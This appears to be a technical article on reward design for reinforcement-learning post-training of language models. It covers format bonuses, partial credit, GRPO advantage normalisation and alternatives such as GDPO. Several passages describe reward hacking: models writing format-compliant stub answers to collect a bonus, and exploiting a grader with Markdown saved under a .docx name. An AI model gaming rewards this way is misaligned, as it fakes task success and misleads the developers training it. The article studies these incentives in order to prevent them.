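| Prompts | Solve rate | Attempts that lose the format | Average reward of an attempt | Reward of a stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 5% | 0.695 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 8% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.1 |
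| Hard | 1% | 40% | 0.07 | 0.1 |

Across all the prompts, honest attempts average 0.31, three times as much as stubs. But a model that tried the easy and medium prompts and wrote stubs for the hard ones would average 0.32. Only a bonus below 0.025 would remove the incentive to write stubs for the hard prompts, which are the ones designers usually add partial credit for.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept the plain reward even for Fortran, where it gave almost no signal at first. They added advice about common Fortran mistakes to the training prompt, and a starting success rate of 0.09% was enough for learning to begin. If those successes were spread evenly, fewer than 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain one. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but by the end of training the model's benchmark score without the advice in its prompt had risen from 0 to 15%. At a solve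 rate of 0.09%, the partial reward would have favoured stubs if at least 0.4% of attempts crashed.

### How training can stall on a mediocre response

Even if honest attempts never lost the bonus, partial credit could still slow learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the case where a model is much more likely to produce a mediocre response than an excellent one. They found that training can raise the probability of the mediocre response so quickly that the excellent one becomes rarer, despite its higher reward.

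The analysis uses a simple model with one prompt and a short list of possible responses. Each response has a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, so a response becomes more likely when its score rises relative to the others. In the main theorem, changing one response's score does not directly change the others. Training then changes each response's score at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

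The probability matters as much as the advantage. In Shang and colleagues' example, the best response has a reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the best response starts at a probability of 5% and the mediocre one at 50%. The average reward is then exactly 0, so each advantage equals the reward:

| Response | Starting probability | Advantage | Rate at which its score grows |
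|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +1 | 0.05 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.8 | 0.40 |
| Each of three bad ones | 15% | −1 | −0.15 |

The mediocre response's score grows eight times as fast as the best one's. Since probabilities depend on relative scores, the probability of the best response falls at first, even though its score is rising. The average reward climbs towards 0.8, which shrinks the best response's advantage to about 0.2. Once the mediocre response has nearly all the probability, the updates become tiny, so the model keeps producing that response for a long time.

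Now suppose the mediocre response also gets −1. The average reward starts at −0.9, so the best response has an advantage of 1.9 and every other response has a small negative advantage. Only the best response's score grows, so its probability rises from the start. The model therefore reaches the best response sooner with this less accurate reward, which treats a fairly good response as worthless.

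Shang and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares the time needed to come close to the highest possible reward with and without the reward for the mediocre response. It shows that the extra delay caused by the mediocre reward can exceed any limit if the best response starts out rare enough. If π is the starting probability of the best response, the time is at least proportional to π^(−14/13) when the mediocre response keeps its reward, and at most proportional to 1/π when it does not. The exponents are close, so at a starting probability of one in a million the two expressions differ by a factor of only about three, ignoring constants. The real difference may be larger, because the first expression is a lower bound and the second is an upper bound.

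The proof also needs strong assumptions. There is only one prompt, the model is a simple softmax over a fixed list of responses, and training follows the exact average update in very small steps, with no sampling noise. The best response must start with a probability below about 1.4%, and the bad responses with a combined probability of at most 10%, so the mediocre response starts with most of the probability. The numerical example has milder conditions and still shows the stall, and Shang and colleagues saw it again when they estimated the updates from sampled responses.

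Partial credit can give the rollouts in a batch non-zero advantages and still move the model in the wrong direction. Designers often want rewards that differ between rollouts at the start of a run, but in the example, the scheme with the higher reward variance is the one that stalls. The variance is 0.82 when the mediocre response gets 0.8, and 0.19 when it gets −1.

A corollary of the theorem covers the situation closest to a format bonus, in which a wrong response gets a middling reward. The wrong response can delay learning if it is more likely than the correct one and its reward is above the current average. For a format bonus, that second condition is easy to work out. If a share *f* of the rollouts follow the format and a share *p* are correct, the average reward is *p* + *wf*. A wrong but well-formatted answer earns *w*, which is above the average when

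*p* < *w*(1 − *f*)

With *w* = 0.1 and half of the responses in the right format, training pushes the model towards well-formatted wrong answers on prompts with a solve rate below 5%. At 90% compliance, this threshold falls to 1%, and at full compliance the push disappears. By then, however, correct answers may have become so rare that most groups give no update.

In some cases, according to the same analysis, a mistaken reward does little harm. A response with a reward below the current average generally loses probability, so a small bonus for wrong answers rarely matters on prompts the model already solves fairly often. Rewarding a response that starts out extremely unlikely also has little effect, because the model hardly ever produces it. This second protection does not last, because Shang and colleagues can prove such a response harmless only if its starting probability is below a threshold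 that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

Similarity between responses may be the most important complication. If raising the score of the mediocre response also raises the score of the best one, the mediocre reward need not cause a stall. If the two are extremely similar, the model may need the mediocre reward to reach the best response. If raising one lowers the other, the stall gets worse. A serious but wrong program probably has more in common with a correct program than a line that prints "0" does, so partial credit should be safer when only serious attempts can earn it. This is an inference from the mathematics, and applying it requires a checker that can recognise a serious attempt.

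To test the idea on real language models, Shang and colleagues added the same two instructions to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 rollouts per prompt, and compared two rewards. Both gave 1 for following both instructions and 0 for following neither. For following only one, the first reward gave 0.5 and the second gave 0.

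When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, the 0.5 reward could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When it followed the two about equally often at the start, both rewards usually worked. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

With an all-or-nothing reward, the model may instead learn neither instruction. In the setting where this reward taught Qwen both, it did so in only about half of the runs, and Qwen learned neither in the rest. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses early on, and the outcome varied even with a fixed random seed. With some other pairs of instructions, the 0.5 reward quickly taught both, even though one was initially much easier. The all-or-nothing reward sometimes failed completely with these pairs, which often happened when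 the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. Shang and colleagues tried several pairs for each model and reported ones they considered representative, so their results don't show how often each outcome occurs.

These results don't show that either reward is better in general. A designer who can train several times might accept a reward that fails half the time, since three independent runs would have an 88% chance of at least one success. For a designer who can train only once, learning one instruction may be better than risking both. The designer could also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun, Cao and colleagues on models that almost never succeed at first, in which starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing worked better than using all-or-nothing throughout.

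The stall also shows a limit of potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers which policies rank highest but not how long training takes to find them. In the example above, the reward of 0.8 was the mediocre response's true value, so the ranking was correct, but training still stalled.

### Why hard prompts shift the balance towards format

The difficulty of a prompt also decides how much of each update comes from the format bonus. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, worked this out for a reward with three levels: α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. They assume that every correct answer also follows the format, as is the case with a strict parser. The reward can then be written as

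*R* = γ + (α − β) × (correct) + (β − γ) × (format followed)

where each bracket is again 1 or 0. A correct answer gets both terms, which bring its reward to α. For an ordinary format bonus, α is 1 + *w*, β is *w* and γ is 0, so the two gaps are 1 and *w*.

For each rollout, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout's reasoning more likely. The expected update is the average, over all rollouts, of this direction multiplied by the reward. The directions average to zero over all the rollouts a model might produce, because the probabilities must always add up to 1, so the constant γ contributes nothing. The correctness term counts only for correct rollouts, which are a share *P*(correct) of the total, and the format term counts only for well-formatted ones. This leaves

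update = (α − β) × *P*(correct) × *D*(correct) + (β − γ) × *P*(format) × *D*(format)

where *D*(correct) is the average direction among the correct rollouts and *D*(format) is the average direction among the well-formatted ones. The first part favours reasoning that leads to right answers, and the second favours reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers of any quality.

The size of the bonus is fixed, but *P*(correct) is not. Take *w* = 0.1 and a format that the model follows 90% of the time:

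| Solve rate on the prompt | Weight on correctness | Weight on format | Format's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.09 | 15% |
| 9% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.09 | 99% |

When a model solves 9% of problems, a bonus worth a tenth of a correct answer has as much weight as correctness, and at 1% it has nine times as much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model will tend to exploit the reward on problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to format.

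The effect of each term depends on its direction as well as its weight. If every rollout follows the format, *D*(format) is the average over all rollouts, which is zero, so the format term has no effect at any weight. The danger is greatest when a fair number of rollouts miss the format and the reasoning affects which ones do. Suppose that long working sometimes hits the token limit and short working never does. The format term then favours short working, and on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, the correctness term may be too weak to prevent this. The analysis also covers only the update to the reasoning, not the update to the final answer, where a model could learn to write a box or a tag without changing how it reasons.

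Making the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer negative does nothing by itself to prevent the problem, because the expected update in the formula depends only on the gaps between the reward levels. Rewards of 1.1, 0.1 and 0 produce the same expected update as rewards of 0.1, −0.9 and −1. In both sets, a well-formatted wrong answer earns 0.1 more than a badly formatted one. To reduce the incentive, a designer has to shrink the gap between β and γ relative to the gap between α and β.

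The same reasoning applies to Zeng and colleagues' strict rule about boxed answers. If a correct boxed answer earned 1, both gaps were 1, so the penalty was equivalent to a format bonus with *w* = 1. On a prompt with a 1% solve rate and 50% compliance, format would have fifty times the weight of correctness. This imbalance is consistent with the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B's training under that rule.

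Zhou and colleagues propose a correction that removes the effect of difficulty. It divides each part of the reward by how often the model earns it:

corrected *R* = (α − β)/*P*(correct) × (correct) + (β − γ)/*P*(format) × (format followed)

The two probabilities then cancel out of the update, leaving weights of α − β and β − γ on every prompt. With *w* = 0.1, correctness always has 91% of the weight and format has 9%. Developers can estimate the probabilities from the rollouts. Suppose a group of 16 contains one correct answer and 14 well-formatted ones, including the correct one. The correct rollout gets a reward of 16 + 0.11 = 16.11, and each of the other well-formatted rollouts gets 0.11. The correct rollout's reward is now 141 times that of a well-formatted wrong one, up from 11 times before the correction.

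This derivation covers expected updates, and Zhou and colleagues' main experiments test a different training method, based on weighted fine-tuning. In practice, the estimates of *P*(correct) are noisy. If only one of the 16 rollouts were marked correct, it would receive the whole reward of 16, even if it was a lucky guess or the checker made a mistake. Training with GRPO would change the weights again, because the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of the 16 rollouts is correct, the estimate of *P*(correct) is zero and only the format term remains.

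## How group scoring changes the effect of a weight

Zhou and colleagues' formula describes expected updates before GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards. Because of that division, the same *w* can have very little effect on the update from one group and completely determine the update from another.

### One group at several weights

Suppose a prompt gets eight rollouts. One is correct and formatted, three are wrong but formatted, and four are neither. Their rewards are 1 + *w*, *w* and 0. With *w* = 0.1 the group average is (1.1 + 3 × 0.1)/8 = 0.175 and the standard deviation is 0.353, so a wrong, formatted answer has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.175)/0.353 = −0.21. The same calculation at other weights gives:

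| Rollout | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.1 | *w* = 0.25 | *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and formatted (one) | +2.65 | +2.62 | +2.53 | +1.98 |
| Wrong but formatted (three) | −0.38 | −0.21 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Neither (four) | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.90 |

At *w* = 0.1, the bonus only reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, but at *w* = 1, training makes the wrong, formatted answers more likely. Because there are three such answers, together they receive 45% of the group's positive advantage.

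The sign changes when *w* exceeds the group's average reward, *p* + *wf*, as in Shang and colleagues' analysis of stalling (*p* is the share of correct rollouts and *f* the share of formatted ones). Solved for *w*, the condition is

*w* > *p*/(1 − *f*)

In the example the threshold is 0.125/0.5 = 0.25. Here *p* and *f* describe one sampled group, not the whole policy. A policy can be correct 1% of the time, but a group of eight with any correct answers is at least 1/8 correct, so its threshold is always above 1/8. A bonus of 0.1 therefore never reinforces a wrong answer in such a group. In general, a bonus *w* of up to 1/*G* never reinforces a wrong answer in a group of *G* rollouts that contains a correct one. With sixteen rollouts this limit is 0.0625, and a bonus of 0.1 can reinforce wrong answers if only one rollout is correct and no more than five are formatted.

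Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much one group counts compared with another. It doesn't change any of these signs or the balance between the two rewards inside a group, where being formatted is always worth *w* times as much as being correct. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the variance of a summed reward is the sum of the variances of its parts and the covariances between them. In the example with *w* = 0.1, correctness supplies 88% of the variance, the covariance between correctness and format 10%, and format alone 2%. The standard deviation therefore depends mostly on correctness, and the bonus is small relative to it.

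### Groups with no correct answer

If the one correct rollout is wrong too, four of the eight rollouts are formatted and none is correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are then both *w*/2. A formatted rollout gets (*w* − *w*/2)/(*w*/2) = +1 and an unformatted one gets −1. The weight cancels, so a bonus of 0.01 produces the same update as a bonus of 1.

The table gives the difference in advantage between a wrong answer with the format and a wrong answer without it:

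| *w* | One of eight correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 |

Lowering *w* weakens the bonus in groups that contain a success, where it was doing little harm, but leaves it at full strength in all-wrong groups, which are common on hard prompts. If a share *f* of the rollouts in an all-wrong group are formatted, those rollouts get an advantage of +√((1 − *f*)/*f*) and the rest get −√(*f*/(1 − *f*)), neither of which depends on *w*. If only one rollout in eight is formatted, it gets +2.65, the same advantage a lone correct answer in a group of eight gets under a plain outcome reward.

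Dividing by a group's standard deviation causes little distortion when rewards are 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products, calculates that for groups of eight the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51, because the standard deviation of any group with mixed rewards lies between 0.33 and 0.5. A format bonus of 0.1 adds groups with a standard deviation as low as 0.033. The same problem arose in the recommender study with a fractional reward, the share of up to 40 people who had named an item. A hit on an item that one person named could get the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged, but another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally. The study describes the amplification as a worst case.

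The small constant in the denominator keeps the weight from cancelling completely, but it has little effect unless the bonus is very small. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant of 0.0001. With that value, a bonus of 0.01 still gives advantages of ±0.98, and they fall to about ±0.33 only when the bonus shrinks to about 0.0001.

Discarding all-wrong groups, as DAPO does, avoids the problem if the filter checks only whether the outcome reward varies. If it checks the total reward instead, an all-wrong group with mixed formatting stays in the batch. But a designer who added the bonus to get some signal from all-wrong groups would lose that signal by discarding them. A tiny bonus is effective during a cold start because of the same cancellation that makes it dangerous on hard prompts.

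### A small reward that took over training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) proved a version of this cancellation for agents and tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most runs used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with up to 50 steps per task and a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step the agent also predicted features of what it would see next, such as its location, and a program scored the prediction between 0 and 1. If Φₜ is the score at step t, the step earned an extra reward of λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), with λ normally 0.1. Over an episode these extra rewards add up to λ times the difference between the last score and the first, so with λ at 0.1 they could change the total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

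This looks like potential-based shaping, but Ng and colleagues' guarantee does not cover it, because the potential here depends on the policy's own predictions.

Wang's Proposition 1 concerns a group in which every rollout fails. The total reward of rollout *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *C* + λ*s*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ

where *C* is the task reward they all share, *s*ᵢ is the accumulated change in the prediction score, and *v*ᵢ is the accumulated penalty for invalid actions. *C* drops out when the group average is subtracted, which leaves

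*A*ᵢ = [λ(*s*ᵢ − average *s*) − (*v*ᵢ − average *v*)] / (σ + ε)

Here σ is the standard deviation of λ*s* − *v* and ε is the small constant. If the spread of λ*s* is much larger than both the spread of the penalties and ε, the advantage approaches (*s*ᵢ − average *s*)/σₛ, which does not contain λ. Here σₛ is the standard deviation of *s*. If the penalties dominate instead, the advantage depends only on them. λ therefore matters only when the two spreads are of similar size. A plain format bonus has no competing term, so its spread is easily large enough, and the only real requirement for λ to have no effect is that every answer be wrong.

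Wang ran the 4-billion-parameter agent with the prediction reward's weight, λ, at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages reached 7 to 9 in all three runs, with no trend. All three agents ended at 0% or 1% success, compared with 49.5% for an agent trained without the prediction reward. In the collapsed runs, predictions became perfect while the agent used up its 50 steps and achieved nothing, because familiar surroundings are easy to predict. More failures meant more groups in which every attempt failed, which increased the prediction reward's influence further. Gradually reducing λ to zero prevented the collapse only when the reduction finished early in training.

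Wang then kept subtracting the group average but stopped dividing by the standard deviation. With the prediction reward still in place, success rose to 51.6%. The same change without the prediction reward gave 52.6%, so the reward no longer hurt success but didn't improve it either. Keeping the division and dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Most of these figures come from single runs, but Wang puts the standard error at 3.4 points, far too small to explain the gap between 1% and 51.6%.

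The algebra carries over to format bonuses, but the collapse may not. An agent that moves around keeps producing differences in prediction score, while a format bonus stops having any effect once every rollout in the group complies. The scale also differs. Wang's software pooled every step of the four rollouts in a group, about 200 values, and one value among 200 can lie much further from the average than one among eight. When each response gets a single score, no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65. (A bonus for each well-formed tool call, in software that pools steps in this way, would lose that protection.)

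Wang's baseline agents trained without the prediction reward but still had a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is closer to a format term. The penalty went through the same division, and the agents had the same exposure to all-fail groups early on, yet none collapsed. This is only one penalty in one environment, but it is a better guide to format bonuses than the prediction reward.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

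Other researchers had already removed the division in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant of GRPO that only subtracts the group average. With *w* = 0.1, the correct rollout in the running example then gets +0.925 and rollouts in the all-wrong group get ±0.05, so the bonus is again the size the designer chose.

Removing the division also changes how much each prompt contributes to learning correctness. For 0/1 rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update without the division is proportional to the variance of the group's rewards rather than their standard deviation. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 20% of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 44% under ordinary GRPO. Hard prompts, which are often the ones the designer cares about, therefore count for less.

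Whether removing the standard deviation helps seems to depend on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing it improved results when a learned model supplied dense, noisy scores, and made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. A correctness reward plus a format bonus fits neither description well. The bonus measures format exactly, but when every attempt in a group is wrong, it gives almost no indication of which one came closest to the answer.

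Restoring a bonus to its intended size may also leave it too small. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call tools and tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, averaging five runs for each method. Ordinary GRPO produced the correct format in 76.33% of responses. GRPO without division by the standard deviation produced it in 0%, compared with 4.74% for the untrained model. Accuracy was almost unaffected, at 29.26% without the division and 30.18% with it.

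Liu and colleagues treat this as a sign of unstable training, but a simpler explanation is possible. Their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward from 0 to 1, so format was a small part of the total. Under ordinary GRPO, the division would have amplified the format reward to full strength in groups whose rollouts all scored the same on correctness. Without it, the format signal may have been too weak to learn from. They did not test this explanation, for instance by raising the format weight, and they tried the variant on only one model.

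### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, is the method that Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed instead. Their complaint about GRPO is that it gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Take two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO produces −0.71 and +0.71. If they are 0 and 2, because one rollout earned both rewards, it produces −0.71 and +0.71 again. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts, so they are smaller than the ±1 that the formula used so far would give.)

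GDPO changes the order of the steps:

1. It computes a separate advantage for each reward, subtracting that reward's group average and dividing by that reward's standard deviation.
2. It multiplies each of these advantages by the designer's weight and adds them up.
3. It normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

In the two-rollout case the totals 0 and 1 still give ±0.71, but 0 and 2 now give ±1.41 before the last step. The effect on a format bonus is easier to see in the running example. With *w* = 0.1, the three methods compare as follows:

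| Method | Correct and formatted | Wrong but formatted | Neither | All-wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.62 | −0.21 | −0.50 | ±1 |
| Without the standard deviation | +0.925 | −0.075 | −0.175 | ±0.05 |
| GDPO, before batch normalisation | +2.75 | −0.28 | −0.48 | ±0.1 |

In the all-wrong group, the correctness advantages are all zero and the format advantages are ±1, which GDPO then multiplies by *w*. The last step uses one scale for the entire batch, so it does not cancel *w*. GDPO therefore keeps the bonus small on hard prompts, while rare correct answers still get the extra weight that comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation.

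GDPO introduces its own distortion. Olaleye and colleagues show that it in effect multiplies each reward by *w*/σ on every prompt, where σ is that reward's standard deviation in the group. This correction is mild for 0/1 rewards, but it can greatly magnify meaningless differences in a continuous reward, such as a length score. It is also not always a fault to give equal advantages to responses with equal total rewards. Olaleye and colleagues note that adding the rewards before normalising is consistent with the designer's weights if those weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards, though they adopt a different reading for their own method. On the raw-reward reading, two responses with the same total are equally good by the designer's standard.

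With *w* = 1 and a checker that reads untagged answers, a correct answer without tags and a wrong answer with them both earn 1, so GRPO treats them alike because of the weight the designer chose. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *BalCapRLa* that, for continuous rewards, the advantage under GRPO depends on a response's separate rewards only through their total. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so two responses with totals of 0 and 1 get the same advantages as two with totals of 0 and 2, and no choice of weights can prevent this.

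In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GDPO instead of GRPO raised its accuracy from 30.18% to 32.81% and its rate of correct format from 76.33% to 80.66%. The gains were smaller for the 3-billion-parameter model, with accuracy rising from 39.20% to 40.87% and correct format from 81.64% to 82.23%.

### What happened when the weight changed

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested how much the weight matters. They used competition mathematics to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The second reward depends on length, not format, but like a format bonus, it is much easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer. Before training, 85.6% of the model's responses to AIME problems were over the limit. With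 both rewards weighted equally, GRPO cut this to 2.1% and GDPO to 0.2%, while AIME accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO.

They then lowered the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of over-long AIME responses changed by less than half a percentage point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO, and not always upward. The share clearly rose under both methods only at 0.25.

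The cancellation does not seem to be the main cause, because GDPO was almost as insensitive as GRPO, and under GDPO the weight does not cancel in all-wrong groups. Liu and colleagues think the length reward was so much easier to earn that the model maximised it at almost any weight. If the model can earn a reward in full with little loss of correctness, that reward will end up near its maximum whether its weight is 1 or 0.5. The weight should matter more when the two rewards compete, and giving the length reward only for correct answers did make the model respond more predictably to changes in weight.

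The final compliance rate is a poor guide to whether a format bonus's weight, *w*, was too high. Training with *w* = 1 and *w* = 0.1 could produce the same compliance rate but reinforce very different numbers of wrong answers.

### Results from other groups

Later comparisons of GDPO with GRPO have been less favourable than NVIDIA's. Olaleye and colleagues compared them on tool calling with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and NVIDIA's own code. Hu, Jing and colleagues compared them on programming, with seven rewards that included a format term weighted at 0.05. The scores are percentages on problems outside the training set:

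| Comparison | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling, 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, two rewards | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, three rewards | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, four rewards | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Hu, Jing and colleagues, 0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Hu, Jing and colleagues, 1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
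| Hu, Jing and colleagues, 3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| Hu, Jing and colleagues, 7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |

With two rewards, accuracy and format, GDPO and GRPO were level in training as well. This case is the closest to an ordinary format bonus, but Olaleye and colleagues gave the format reward only when the accuracy reward was above zero, so a completely wrong answer could not earn it. This condition already removed most of the problem that GDPO might have solved. With three rewards, GDPO was clearly ahead on average, though GRPO's scores varied widely between runs. Ye and colleagues also report an improvement over GRPO when training models to caption images with three continuous rewards.

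*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four failed attempts to train a search agent with Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization. This method is closely related to NVIDIA's GDPO and shares its abbreviation, but the two are different. Both normalise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. The agent answered questions by searching, and its five rewards covered answer accuracy, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundant searches and the agent's actions. The first version, which normalised all five separately, failed. The second was unstable or crashed, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. An earlier agent trained on a single combined reward did learn.

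Verma argues that the accuracy signal became diluted. Normalising rewards separately puts a minor penalty on the same scale as correctness, and unless the weights shrink it again, four minor rewards can easily outweigh correctness. Verma also blames correlation, arguing that because the rewards rise and fall together, normalising them separately produces updates that partly cancel. This is less convincing and can't be the whole explanation, because rewards that rise together reinforce one another when added, as Olaleye and colleagues show algebraically. Updates cancel only when rewards pull in opposite directions, as when more searching improves the grounding of an answer but costs more.

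These results are not a fair test of NVIDIA's method. Verma recorded no best score for any of the four versions, and the successful agent also had a correctness gate and another technique for keeping its outputs varied. Wang's comparison was better controlled, and it showed that separate normalisation limits the harm from a bad extra reward but does not make the reward useful. Two agents with the prediction reward normalised separately avoided the collapse but finished at 27.9% and 32.1%, below comparable agents trained without that reward.

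### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

The only correct rollout in the running example always scores above the others. But when a reward has several parts, GRPO can give a correct response a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proved this in a study of models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Its method is unrelated to GDPO.

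Let correctness be worth α, and let the extra rewards average *r*₁ among the correct responses and *r*₀ among the wrong ones. The total reward then averages α + *r*₁ for correct responses and *r*₀ for wrong ones. If *r*₀ is larger than α + *r*₁, the correct responses average less than the whole group, so at least one of them falls below the group average and has a negative advantage. With a single format bonus of weight *w*, this can happen only if *w* is greater than 1, because the shares of correct and wrong responses that earn the bonus can't differ by more than 100 percentage points.

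This condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Yan and colleagues present it as both. One correct response can fall below the group average even when correct responses as a whole are well above it. Suppose the checker accepts untagged answers. A correct, unformatted response then earns 1 and the group averages *p* + *wf*, so the response's advantage is negative whenever *p* + *wf* > 1. With *w* = 0.1, the average is 1.025 in a group of sixteen where fourteen responses are correct and formatted, one is correct but unformatted, and one is neither. With *w* = 1, the advantage is negative whenever *p* + *f* > 1, which is common on easy prompts.

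The most extreme case is a group in which every answer is right. If seven of eight responses are formatted, the eighth scores −2.65, and *w* again cancels. This may do little harm, because the other seven probably contain similar reasoning and their scores total +2.65. The negative score is more worrying if the unformatted response also differs in some other way, such as by working through the problem at greater length.

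In Yan and colleagues' experiments the extra rewards were for short proofs and for avoiding repetition, each weighted equally with correctness. They averaged ten runs for each method:

| Training | MiniF2F, share proved | MathOlympiadBench, problems solved | PutnamBench, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 61 | 27 |
| GRPO, all three rewards | 83.2% | 59 | 24 |
| Sign of the advantage set by correctness | 85.3% | 62 | 31 |

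Adding the extra rewards to ordinary GRPO made proofs shorter but lowered accuracy. The drops in accuracy are small, and Yan and colleagues did not count how many correct proofs received negative advantages, so the table is consistent with their explanation but does not confirm it. The model in the third row was also trained on a set with more hard problems than the other two, because they gave each method the mix that suited it best.

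In the third row's remedy, correctness determines the sign of the advantage and the extra rewards determine only its size. The method rescales the extra rewards within the group to a score between 0 and 1. A correct response gets that score as its advantage, and a wrong one gets the score minus 1. In the running example, the correct answer would get +1, the wrong but formatted answers 0, and the rest −1. In an all-wrong group, the formatted answers would get 0 and the others −1. The size of *w* makes no difference in either group, and no wrong answer gets a positive advantage. Formatted answers still become somewhat more likely when the unformatted ones lose probability, so the model can learn the format from an all-wrong group. The method has two gaps. A correct response with the lowest extra score in its group gets an advantage of 0, so it isn't directly reinforced. Above a chosen pass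 rate, the method also returns to ordinary normalised scores, which don't guarantee the sign.

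## Choosing between a bonus, a gate and a penalty

Yan and colleagues protected correct answers by changing the training algorithm. A designer can often get similar protection by adding a gate to the reward function. A gate is a rule that includes one reward term only if another condition, usually correctness, is met.

### Four responses under five rules

A response can be right or wrong, and formatted or not. Suppose the outcome reward is 1, the format term is worth 0.1, and the checker can read an answer outside the tags. The usual forms of the format term then give these totals:

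| Rule | Right, formatted | Right, unformatted | Wrong, formatted | Wrong, unformatted | Solve rate needed to beat a stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added bonus | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 4% |
| Format required before correctness counts | 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 6.7% |
| Bonus only if correct | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | anything above 0 |
| Penalty for bad format | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 4% |
| Bonus withdrawn, after the cut-off step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | anything above 0 |

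The last column gives the solve rate above which an honest attempt earns more on average than a stub answer that always follows the format. These rates apply when 40% of honest attempts miss the format, and correct and incorrect attempts miss it equally often.

The penalty and the added bonus produce the same update, because every total in the penalty row is 0.1 below the matching total in the added-bonus row. The penalty may still look safer, because under it no wrong answer earns a positive reward.

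A bonus and a penalty stop being equivalent if the reward has a floor. One worked example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.5 for a missing box and then raises any negative total to 0. A response that earns nothing else therefore scores 0 with or without the box. Bonuses and penalties also differ when they apply to each event. A bonus for each valid tool call encourages an agent to make more calls, while an agent can avoid a penalty for each invalid call by making fewer.

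Requiring the correct format before correctness counts puts the most pressure on format, since a right answer in the wrong form earns nothing. This makes sense when nobody can use a malformed output. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes agents that had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. A grader that read only the text could give partial credit to plain Markdown saved under a .docx name, so the paper multiplied the grader's score by 1 for a valid file and by 0 for an invalid one. One model's training reward rose steadily with this check, but without it the reward collapsed after step 40 and the model's outputs became much more random. Exploiting the grader should raise the training reward, so the collapse suggests that training had also become unstable.

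Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes the incentive to write stubs. It also means the format term has no effect in a group where every answer is wrong, because every reward is 0. In a group where every answer is right but only some are formatted, the size of the bonus still cancels when rewards are normalized, and the unformatted answers get negative advantages.

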